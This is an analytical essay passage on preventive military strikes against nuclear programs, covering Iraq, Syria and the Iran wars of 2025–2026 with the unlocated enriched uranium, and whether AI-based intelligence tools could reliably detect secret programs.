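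Fuhrmann and Kreps think the two Israeli raids succeeded partly because each target was concentrated in one place. Since this was true in both countries, it can't explain why Iraq started again and Syria did not. Foreign help is a better explanation. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that a strike can make suppliers less willing to deal with the target, as when France refused to help Iraq after 1981. But Iraq had hundreds of scientists and a large oil income, and it found West German companies willing to sell it centrifuge technology. Syria had one main supplier and few experts of its own.

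The attack rule can account for this if s includes the chance that the target cannot rebuild. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of destroying a plant and L is 100. If the target has a 20% chance of rebuilding, s is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and a rival that is certain about the program should accept a cost of up to 72. If the chance of rebuilding is 80%, s falls to 0.18 and the rival should accept a cost of no more than 18.

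Iraq also shows that a strike can affect how much the target wants a bomb, as well as destroy its equipment. In 1981 Saddam lost a reactor but kept his scientists, his income and his freedom to work in secret, and the attack gave him a stronger reason to want a bomb. After 1991 the program stopped. He still had most of the scientists, many of whom could have restarted it, but inspectors were in the country and sanctions limited what he could buy.

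Kreps and Fuhrmann find that the attacks that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb. Attacks at that stage have the least support in international law, and the evidence is also weakest then. When Olmert asked Bush to strike Syria, the two governments had photographs from inside the reactor, but the American agencies could not say with confidence that Syria was building a weapon.

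## Iran: repeated strikes and missing uranium, 2025 and 2026

Iran's nuclear program was much less secret than Iraq's or Syria's. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and for most of the next 23 years IAEA inspectors measured how much uranium Iran had enriched. Israel and the United States knew where the main plants were, and both often said they might use force. They did not bomb the plants until June 2025, and they attacked Iran again in February 2026. By December 2026 Iran had no known nuclear weapon, but the inspectors no longer knew where its most highly enriched uranium was.

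### Why nobody attacked for two decades

Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons and says it enriches uranium for civilian power. American intelligence agencies believe it worked on a warhead until 2003. The United States invaded neighboring Iraq that year, and fear of being next may have helped persuade Iran to stop. Iran then kept improving its ability to make fissile material, but as far as outsiders could tell, it had not decided to build a bomb. British and American analysts have called this strategy hedging.

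Hedging gave Iran's enemies less reason to attack, because they might have started a war over a bomb that Iran would never finish. They also had safer ways to slow Iran's nuclear program. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, Israel assassinated several Iranian scientists, and Israel and the United States sabotaged centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium no further than 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and Iran later began enriching to 60%.

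An attack also looked dangerous. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supplied, had by most estimates well over 100,000 rockets and missiles that it could fire from just across Israel's border. Iran had ballistic missiles of its own and could close the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. For years, American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were also within easy reach of Iran and its allies.

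Israel also doubted that it could succeed alone. Iran had built its second enrichment plant, Fordo, inside a mountain, and only the United States had a conventional bomb heavy enough to threaten it. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, favored a strike in the early 2010s, but several of his security chiefs opposed it. In the attack rule from the first section, Israel had a high C and a low s.

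### How an attack became less dangerous

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israel fought Hamas and Iran's other allies. In 2024 it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. Hezbollah accepted a truce that November. In December rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Iran lost the land route it had used to arm Hezbollah, and Israeli aircraft could now cross Syria with little risk.

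Iran's own forces also did poorly that year. They fired missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, after Israel struck the Iranian consulate in Damascus, and again in October, after Israel killed leaders allied with Iran. Israel and its partners shot down most of the missiles and drones. Israel responded in April by hitting the radar of a Russian-made air-defense battery near Isfahan that protected Natanz, and in October it struck more of these batteries.

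These exchanges weakened Iran, and Israel also learned from them how much harm to expect from a war. In an example with invented numbers, a strike is worth 50 units to Israel. Before 2024 a cautious planner might have expected 40 units of harm from Hezbollah, 20 from Iranian missiles, and 20 from lost aircraft and diplomatic damage, for a total of 80. If the planner then cut those figures to 10, 15 and 15, the total would fall to 40 and the strike would look worthwhile.

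Meanwhile, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was growing. Uranium at that level contains less than one unwanted atom for each atom of uranium-235, compared with four at 20%, and civilian power plants don't use it. Israel also had a reason to hurry, because Hezbollah could rearm and Iran could replace its air defenses.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day. It must have prepared such a large operation well before the vote, so the finding probably affected how Israel justified the attack more than whether it attacked.

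### What Russia and China did

Russia had built Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, and sold Iran air defenses. In January 2025 the two governments signed a partnership treaty, but it did not oblige either to defend the other. China bought most of Iran's oil exports. Neither Russia nor China entered the fighting in 2025 or 2026. When strikes landed about 12 kilometers from Bushehr in March 2026, Russia's state nuclear company stopped building new reactors there and evacuated non-essential staff.

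Russia and China gave Iran limited, mostly diplomatic support. Neither vetoed the Security Council resolution that condemned Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states during the 2026 war. They did vote against the IAEA board's decision of September 9, 2026, to report Iran to the Security Council. The decision passed 23 to 3, with Niger also opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council is unlikely to act on the report because Russia and China can veto any new measures.

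In November the two countries joined Iran in a statement that inspections could not fully resume until the attacks and threats ended. They also called for "credible assurances" against new attacks, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. (Al-Manar is Hezbollah's television channel.)

None of this gave Iran a protector in Debs and Monteiro's strict sense, or even what Narang calls shelter. The United States, which sheltered Pakistan in the 1980s, had some influence over India. Russia and China could not restrain the United States in the same way, and they were not willing to fight it. Their vetoes might block new sanctions on Iran, but Israel and the United States could bomb it without the Security Council's approval.

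### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. It attacked more than a dozen locations, including Natanz, the nuclear complex at Isfahan, military bases, and the homes of commanders and scientists. The United States joined in shortly after 2 a.m. Iranian time on June 22. B-2 bombers dropped 14 very heavy bunker-busting bombs on Fordo and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, but it gave advance warning, and nobody died. A ceasefire followed on June 24.

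By Israeli counts, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the war. They killed around 30 people. American crews reportedly used more than 100 THAAD missile-defense interceptors, which cost roughly $13 million each. The United States can make only a small number of these each year, so a longer war could have left it short of interceptors.

Everyone agreed that the bombs had done serious damage, but not on how much time they had bought.

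| Source | Assessment after the strikes |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Program "obliterated" |
| Later American official estimate | Program set back about two years |
| Leaked report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | Sites damaged; program delayed by a few months |
| Israeli intelligence | Sites damaged, program not destroyed |
| IAEA | "Enormous damage" to the sites |
| Iran | At first "quite superficial" damage, later "significant and serious" |

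Some of these assessments are compatible because they may estimate different things. Replacing thousands of centrifuges and the halls that held them could well take two years. But if Iran still had its 60% uranium and a few hundred working centrifuges, it might need only months to make material for a bomb. Most of the sources also had a stake in how severe the damage appeared. Trump wanted to claim success, while Iran first wanted to look unhurt and later to have the world condemn the attack.

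### The war that began on February 28, 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the United States began its largest military buildup in the Middle East since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear program in February when Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted it, although he had said in 2025 that the strikes had obliterated it. The IAEA could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, but it had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

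Israel and the United States attacked on February 28. The Israeli air force said it struck 500 military targets in its first wave. The initial strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. The attackers soon hit Natanz again, and on March 3 they destroyed a site called Min Zadai, which Israeli officials alleged was a secret underground weapons facility.

The nuclear program was only one reason for this war. Trump said the purpose was regime change and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, called the attack pre-emptive, but Iran denied that it had intended to attack the United States. To the extent that the war was meant to stop Iran from building a bomb in the future, it was preventive.

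Iran retaliated within hours against Israel, American bases and Gulf states that hosted them. Its first targets included the radars that warn of missiles and guide interceptors, and it destroyed at least one THAAD radar. It also stopped trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption of oil supplies ever recorded. Its attacks on the Gulf states led Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain to strike back.

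| | June 2025 | From February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fighting | 12 days | About 40 days before the first ceasefire, then further clashes |
| Deaths in Iran | More than 1,000 | 3,375 (UN humanitarian office) to 7,650 (the rights group Hengaw) |
| Deaths in Israel | About 30 | 23 by April 23 |
| American troops killed | None | At least 13 in the first 40 days |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Closed or badly disrupted for most of the period |

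The 2026 death tolls are estimates from different sources, and none is final. The table leaves out Lebanon, where fighting between Israel and Hezbollah resumed in March and killed 4,386 people, according to the Lebanese health ministry. The US Department of Defense put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November.

The second war did far more harm to the attackers and the rest of the world than the first did, although Iran was weaker when it began. One likely reason is that the attackers had larger aims. In June 2025 Iran's leaders could expect to survive if they limited their response, so they had reason to leave the strait open. In February 2026 the attackers killed the supreme leader and called for the government's overthrow, so his successors had little to gain from restraint. By contrast, Israel kept quiet about its 2007 raid in Syria to give Assad a reason not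 to respond. C therefore depends on the attacker's aims as well as on the weapons the target has left.

Iran could do great harm with its missiles and its position on the strait, even with no chance of winning the war, much as North Korea could with its artillery near Seoul. That threat prevented a strike on North Korea in 1994 but not on Iran. Trump may have underestimated the harm, perhaps because Iran had held back in 2025, or he may have expected it and thought the war worthwhile anyway. In November he said he would "do it again", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). By then his party had lost control of Congress, and Vice President JD Vance had written that the war was the reason they lost.

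### Where is the uranium?

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Since the bombing, Iran has not let them return to the damaged sites or told them what happened to the material. The IAEA wrote in June 2026 that it could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

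Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The number depends on how much uranium a bomb needs and how much Iran would lose in further enrichment. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (60% of 440.9 kilograms), enough for 10.6 bombs if nothing were lost.

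Enriching the stock to 90% would leave some uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contained 20% uranium-235, Iran would get about 252 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, including about 227 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for nine bombs. If Iran ran the process longer and left only 10% in the waste, it would have enough for almost ten. These figures assume that Iran can recover the whole stock and has working centrifuges. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon that works, and the number of bombs would depend on the design.

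Under the first of these assumptions about waste, Iran would need about 49 kilograms of its 60% uranium, a ninth of the stock, to make one bomb. Its enemies would therefore have to account for nearly 90% of the material to rule out even one weapon.

The material is also easy to move. Iran stored most of it as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Ynet also reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. By the calculation above, the share at Isfahan could make five bombs and the share at Fordo one. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure for Fordo, and the whole division is an informed guess. (Elsewhere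 Ynet places all 440 kilograms at Isfahan, but that figure is the total for the country.)

IAEA inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran told the agency about it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency wrote in a confidential report of November 13, 2026, that it did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Grossi thinks much of the 60% uranium is stored. If both are right, Iran may have the uranium and a place to enrich it in the same tunnels. But inspectors do not know whether Iran ever installed centrifuges at the plant or whether the bombing damaged it.

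In the same report, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The Arms Control Association presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium toward the new plant. The vehicles could also be clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance, and satellite images don't show what they are carrying. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach the stock through a narrow opening. They watch the site continuously, so it would be difficult for Iran to move the whole stock unnoticed, but easier to move a few cylinders.

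Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic newspaper, reports that the IAEA also cannot locate 8,599.6 kilograms of Iran's less enriched uranium. This material is less urgent because it would take longer to enrich to weapons grade. But there is about twenty times as much of it as there is 60% uranium, and Iran could use it to replace some of the 60% stock if it had enough centrifuges.

The State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, according to The National. This suggests that American intelligence has important gaps, although a reward can also make Iranian officials suspicious of one another. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked the IAEA and the United Nations to condemn the offer.

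### Inspections and talks up to December 2026

Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 that the bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Iran also fears that the United States will use inspectors' findings to choose new targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA24. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that Grossi had repeatedly said there was no technical obstacle to access.

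Iran has reason to fear that inspections could help its enemies find targets, since Israel and the United States have already bombed sites that inspectors used to visit. But keeping inspectors out also gives Iran time to move or hide material, and it could make the same argument whether or not it was hiding anything. Iran has allowed inspections at Bushehr, but they reveal little about the missing uranium because the reactor there runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%.

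In June 2026 Grossi called the IAEA's channel of communication with Iran "broken", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that in November he proposed "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return before a wider agreement. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran will accept inspections only as part of such an agreement.

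Talks between the United States and Iran have not produced a lasting peace. A two-week ceasefire began on April 8, and after negotiations in Islamabad failed, the United States blockaded Iranian ports. On June 17 the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift the blockades. The agreement broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, and the ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked merchant ships. The large bombing campaign had stopped by November 17, but that day American aircraft hit an Iranian missile site on Qeshm Island, and Iran was still launching drones at targets in the Gulf. The Arms Control Association still writes that the memorandum ended the war.

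The nuclear issue may have been closer to a settlement than the dispute over the strait. An official involved in the talks said Iran had nearly agreed to nuclear concessions in negotiations with Vance earlier in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*. Both sides have since become less flexible. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that not "a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country. On November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to work on domestic issues instead.

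Iran's conditions for new talks include an end to the American blockade, sanctions relief, the release of frozen assets and a formal declaration that the war is over, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Qatar, one of the mediators, said on December 1 that it was still trying to restart negotiations (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran was still trying to control traffic through the strait, and the US Navy was escorting ships through it.

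The usual commitment problem applies to both sides here. The United States fears that Iran will take money and sanctions relief and later build a bomb, while Iran fears that it will be attacked again after giving up its uranium. Iran was negotiating with the United States when it was attacked in June 2025 and again in February 2026, so it has little reason to trust an American promise not to attack. Shipping the uranium abroad would remove the main reason for a preventive strike, but Iran would lose its strongest bargaining chip, and its government would still not be protected from an enemy that wanted to overthrow it.

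### Have the attacks ended the program?

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except perhaps the one at Isfahan. Ynet reports that officials and nuclear experts say this slowed the program significantly but did not eliminate it. Ellie Geranmayeh, who follows the program at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times, "The capability is largely still there." Her claim is strong, given that inspectors cannot say how many centrifuges survive, but some people who know how to build them are still alive, and most experts think much of the enriched uranium survived.

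It is even harder to say whether the attacks prevented a bomb. Iran has not tested or announced one since June 2025, but it had not done so in the previous two decades either. The strikes may have stopped a bomb in time if Iran was preparing to build one, as Israel contends, but there was no imminent bomb to stop if Iran had no plan to finish one. The public evidence does not settle which is true.

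The attacks may also have changed what Iran wants. The attackers killed Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iranian leaders can see that nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested a bomb, while Iran stopped short of one and was attacked twice. They also know that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated their country, which makes it dangerous to build a weapon in secret. Saddam Hussein took that risk after the 1981 raid on Osirak, but he had not yet experienced anything like the bombing of 2025 and 2026. Iran, however, starts with far more enriched uranium than he ever had.

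Debs and Monteiro's theory explains much of this case. Iran was weaker than its attackers and had no ally willing to fight for it. Once Hezbollah could no longer threaten Israel as before, Israel attacked within a year. The theory is less able to explain why Iran refused to give up enrichment. Its leaders knew for twenty years that an attack was possible, yet they neither abandoned the technology nor, as far as anyone has shown, hurried to finish a bomb. This hedging may have been an attempt to get some of the bomb's benefits without provoking a strike, but it worked only as long as an attack looked too dangerous.

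Repeated strikes may also become less effective. In June 2025 Israel and the United States knew where the main plants were, partly because Iran had declared them to inspectors. Now they are looking for a plant whose location the inspectors don't know and for cylinders that may have moved, so s has fallen unless their own intelligence has made up the difference. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors completed the dismantling that bombing had begun, but Iraq had to admit them because it had lost a ground war. Iran has not surrendered, and bombing alone has not forced it to open the sites.

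According to Sky News Arabia, Trump said in late November that if the United States acted again, it would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, though the Americans had seen no real activity there. If so, an attack on it would rest on suspicion alone, like the attacks that Bas and Coe's model predicts after a long period without new evidence.

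## Whether AI could find every secret program

States that considered attacking a nuclear program usually lacked important information. Iraq hid a large program for about ten years, American analysts mistook a Chinese uranium plant for a reactor, and inspectors still cannot say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is. AI could fill some of these gaps because it can search more images, records and messages than any staff of analysts could. In the attack rule from the first section, this added information would raise p, the attacker's confidence that a program is real, and s, the chance that a strike works.

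An attacker has to discover that a program exists and then locate all the parts that matter. If the target may only be hedging, the attacker also has to judge whether its leaders mean to finish a bomb. AI is likely to help most with discovery, but even there researchers have mostly published tests of easier tasks than finding a secret program.

### Searching satellite images

The IAEA uses commercial satellite images to check what states declare, plan inspections and look for undeclared activities. Satellites now take far more pictures than people can examine. BlackSky, an American satellite company, can photograph some places up to 15 times a day. In *Smartflow*, its researchers McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) describe software that searches wide areas for heavy construction. They developed it with data from SMART, a research program of the US intelligence agencies. Software in SMART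 starts with only a region and a period, so it has to select its own images and cope with clouds and faulty sensors. It also has to tell large industrial and commercial buildings from houses, roads and sports fields. The paper shows successful examples from Florida and New Zealand but gives no accuracy figures.

Software like this could direct an analyst to a large new building in a remote desert, but it would not reveal the building's purpose. At al-Kibar, for example, outer walls hid Syria's reactor.

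Other tests involve things that are easier to find than a secret program. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, trained a model to pick out buildings at well-known nuclear complexes. The model found most of them, with some false positives, which saves analysts time at places they already watch. Oxford (2025), in *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection*, reports that the two companies selling the tool claim over 90% accuracy in identifying ships, aircraft and vehicles in radar images. Those objects have distinctive shapes that make them easier to recognize.

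General-purpose models do less well. In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models with no special training for the task on 10,738 satellite images of military subjects from 24 countries. The results were "only moderate". The models often confused places that look alike, such as airports, training grounds and launch sites. Lai and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2026, so the results do not cover models released since. Specially trained models might also do better.

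Researchers are adding thermal images, which can show whether a building gives off heat. For a 2024 talk at Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, one group wrote that no existing method could automatically tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons, because the visual signs are subtle, vary from one facility to another, and are hidden by governments. But the group thought researchers were finally collecting enough data to build a system that could.

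### Purchases, messages and inspections

A state that cannot make everything it needs has to buy parts abroad, often through front companies. Such purchases exposed Pakistan's enrichment program in 1979. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes an earlier two-year project in which researchers used machine learning to search public records for such purchases. They found 50 new leads in more than four million records, and during the project the US government put at least ten of the entities they had identified on an export control list.

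NTI's project is encouraging, but it doesn't support the organization's suggestion that proliferators may one day find it impossible to evade detection. An analyst who finds a suspicious buyer still has to trace the goods to a plant, and a state that learns to make its own parts leaves fewer records.

AI could also transcribe, translate and search huge numbers of intercepted messages. Outsiders can't judge how well this works, because intelligence agencies publish little about their methods. The agencies' tips are essential to the IAEA, which has no comprehensive way of its own to find undeclared facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

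Combining sources may bring the largest gain, since a building, a shipment and a telephone call can each look innocent until someone connects them. *Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (2025) describes a project of this kind at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Researchers placed sensors for radiation, heat, ground vibration, sound and electromagnetic signals around a nuclear facility to work out what was going on inside. Unlike a rival looking for a secret plant, they already knew where the facility was and could put sensors wherever they liked.

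Inspectors do have access to the sites that states declare, and AI already saves them time there. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search camera footage from a training exercise overnight and showed participants the results on the exercise's last day. According to the IAEA's workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), AI already helps the agency review such footage and sort public information, but it cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. Language models still give plausible but false answers, and the workshop's experts advised the agency to build its own tests for satellite images.

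Some of the best evidence still comes from people on the ground. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). AI might have helped them choose where to look, but someone had to take samples at the sites.

### Allison and Herzog's model

AI may also help states hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others find out. They give each side a score, with concealment starting at 20 and detection at 50. Subtracting detection from concealment gives their index, which starts at −30. The chance that others discover a secret attempt depends on this index:

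chance of discovery = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

If the detection score is 10 points above the concealment score, the chance of discovery is 98%. It is 55% if the scores are equal and 12% if concealment is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10%, because Allison and Herzog assume that no state can rule out discovery.

Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. The ceiling represents physical limits, since even a perfect design still requires fissile material. In the slowest scenario, concealment initially doubles about every three years, roughly the pace at which 3D printing spread. In the middle scenario, it doubles every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and o3. In the fastest, it doubles every seven months.

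The model raises detection in steps because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, for example, the IAEA gained wider powers in states that agreed to them. The model adds 5 points to detection in the third year and 4 in the seventh. With heavy investment, it adds 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years, and raises the 0.4 in the formula to 0.6.

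Allison and Herzog also assume that states worldwide make one secret attempt every twenty years on average. In a second version, easier concealment tempts more states to try, and the rate can rise almost fourfold when concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| Pace of AI progress | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Heavy investment, more states tempted |
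|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fastest | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Without the extra temptation, states make only half an attempt per decade on average, so an average of 0.40 undetected attempts per decade means that about four attempts in five escape discovery. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is 33% when that average is 0.40, 59% when it is 0.90, and 76% when it is 1.44.

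The results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection, because the chance of discovery drops steeply as concealment catches up. With ordinary detection, concealment takes the lead after 6.3 years in the slowest scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest. Each year after that adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. Heavy investment in detection achieves little in the fastest scenario because it delays concealment's lead by only about four months.

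In the slowest scenario, heavy investment keeps detection ahead of concealment for the whole decade, but the lead shrinks to about 2 points by the end. Without another upgrade, concealment would overtake detection about four months later. The result of 0.00 therefore depends heavily on the choice of a ten-year period.

Allison and Herzog chose all these numbers, and they present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. Nobody has measured concealment or detection in points. Allison and Herzog support the rate of attempts partly by counting secret programs discovered since 1991, but this count omits any program that nobody found.

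They also apply the 10% minimum once to each attempt, although a real program takes years and gives others many chances to notice it. If the chance of discovery were 10% in each year of a ten-year program, the chance over the whole program would be 65%. They write that raising the minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula it would cut the risk by only about 6%.

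The most doubtful assumption is that concealment could improve as fast as language models do. AI might replace some of the experts a state needs to design a centrifuge or a warhead, but it is less clear how it would hide an excavation or keep hundreds of workers quiet. Allison and Herzog note that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects states to struggle to use new technologies in nuclear programs, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states already have people who can use it. That is a good answer for design work, but much of the work of keeping a program secret is done on building sites.

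### If the detector is an AI leader

Allison and Herzog assume detection would be slow because governments and international bodies take years to approve and adopt new tools. An AI leader's intelligence agencies could adopt them much faster, since they would not need other states' consent to use a new model.

The same equations give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the leader's detection score starts at 50 and follows the same kind of curve as concealment, up to the same ceiling of 120. In the fastest scenario, the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.40 to about 0.13. It doesn't fall to zero because both scores are close to 120 after five years, so detection is barely ahead of concealment.

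If the leader also keeps its best systems from other states, concealment improves only at the middle pace. Detection is still almost 19 points ahead after ten years, and the expected number of undetected attempts is practically zero. The lead keeps shrinking after that, because concealment keeps improving toward the same ceiling. In this example, the AI leader can catch secret programs for about a decade, but it can't count on doing so indefinitely.

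The leader would find it hard to keep useful AI from other states, because a proliferator does not need the best system and companies release capable models that anyone can download. Even if the leader succeeded, a state might still hide a program without AI, as Iraq did in the 1980s.

AI can find a faint pattern in an image, but it can't recover what no satellite photographed and no microphone picked up. New satellites take time to build, and some evidence requires a person at the site. But the leader can search old images and messages again with better AI, an advantage that Allison and Herzog's model leaves out. A state that starts digging today would have to hide from the methods of the next ten years as well as current ones. Finding the program late is still useful if the bomb isn't ready yet.

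The leader may also need to convince others that its evidence is real. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that AI can produce false information and could be used to manipulate satellite images. A proliferator could plant false clues to distract the leader, or dismiss a real photograph as fake. After the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, many governments would be slow to accept a conclusion from an AI system they could not examine.

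### How often a warning would be right

Most states that could run a secret nuclear program are not doing so, so even an accurate detection system can flag more innocent states than guilty ones. Suppose 40 states could run a secret program and 2 are doing so. If the system detects 90% of guilty states and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones, it will flag an average of 1.8 guilty states and 3.8 innocent ones, so only 32% of the flagged states will be guilty. If it detects 99% of guilty states and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, it will flag an average of 1.98 guilty states and 0.38 innocent ones, and 84% of the flagged states will be guilty.

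Some attackers would act on the weaker test. In the earlier example from *Known Unknowns*, a rival attacked a weak state once it was 20% sure the state had a program, and a stronger state once it was 50% sure. The weaker test's warnings are right 32% of the time, so the rival would attack a weak state that was flagged, even though that state is probably innocent. A warning from the better test would lead the rival to attack either state, but about one in six of the states that test flags is still innocent.

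A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If a state fails two independent tests of the weaker kind, the chance that it is cheating rises from 32% after the first to 81% after the second. Inspectors can provide such a check. A second AI system trained on the same images as the first may not provide one, because both could wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless factory.

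Running a test every year would produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of honest states each year and its errors were unrelated, it would produce about four false alarms among 38 honest states in ten years.

It would also be hard to know how accurate such a system was, because there have been few secret nuclear programs to test it on, and they differed from one another. A system that catches 90% of programs would have a 35% chance of finding all ten programs in a test on ten past cases, so a perfect score would not show that it could catch 99%. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), from four US national laboratories, argue that AI tools for this work need rigorous validation.

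Governments already live with unresolved doubt about many states. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it had not finished evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. Nearly all of these are probably honest, so an AI leader that treated every unanswered question as a warning would mostly suspect states with no secret program.

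More accurate warnings would not necessarily mean fewer wars, since in Bas and Coe's model better intelligence often makes war more likely overall.

### Finding every site

An attacker who is certain that a program exists may still not know where all its sites are. Suppose a program has ten important sites and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the finds are independent, the chance of finding all ten is only 60% (0.95^10). To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance at each site.

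Finding one plant might not be independent of finding the others. A defector or a stolen computer could reveal the whole program at once, and then the chance of finding everything would be closer to 95%. This is a reason to expect more from AI that connects sources than from AI that examines one building at a time. But if the state hides several plants the same way, an attacker who misses one is likely to miss the others too.

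The attacker also doesn't know that there are ten sites, so if it has found nine, it can't easily tell whether it is missing one. American planners had this problem in Iraq in 1991, when their target list left out most of the nuclear sites. Iran began building Fordo around 2006, when its nuclear program was already well known, and revealed the plant only in 2009, after Western intelligence services had found it, according to Asia Times.

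If a state has only one enrichment plant and no stock of enriched uranium, destroying the plant stops the program for the time being, even if the attacker misses other sites. A state that already has highly enriched uranium is harder to stop, because the attacker also has to find the containers that hold it, and these don't produce the heat or require the construction that satellites can detect. AI could therefore help most by finding a program early, before the state has highly enriched uranium.

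### What the leaders intend

Technical evidence shows a state's capabilities, but an attacker usually wants to know what the state will do. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) points out that a state building up nuclear capability does not necessarily intend to make a weapon, though the capability may allow it to decide to later. Iran built up its capability for two decades, and outsiders still disagree about what it planned.

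AI might narrow the disagreement if it found an order to build a warhead, or work that had no civilian use. But weapon design leaves few traces, and a careful leader may put very little in writing. Officials also write plans that their leaders never approve. The Brazilian air force proposed a nuclear explosion in 1984, but the president refused. A rival that had intercepted only the proposal would have thought Brazil was about to test a bomb.

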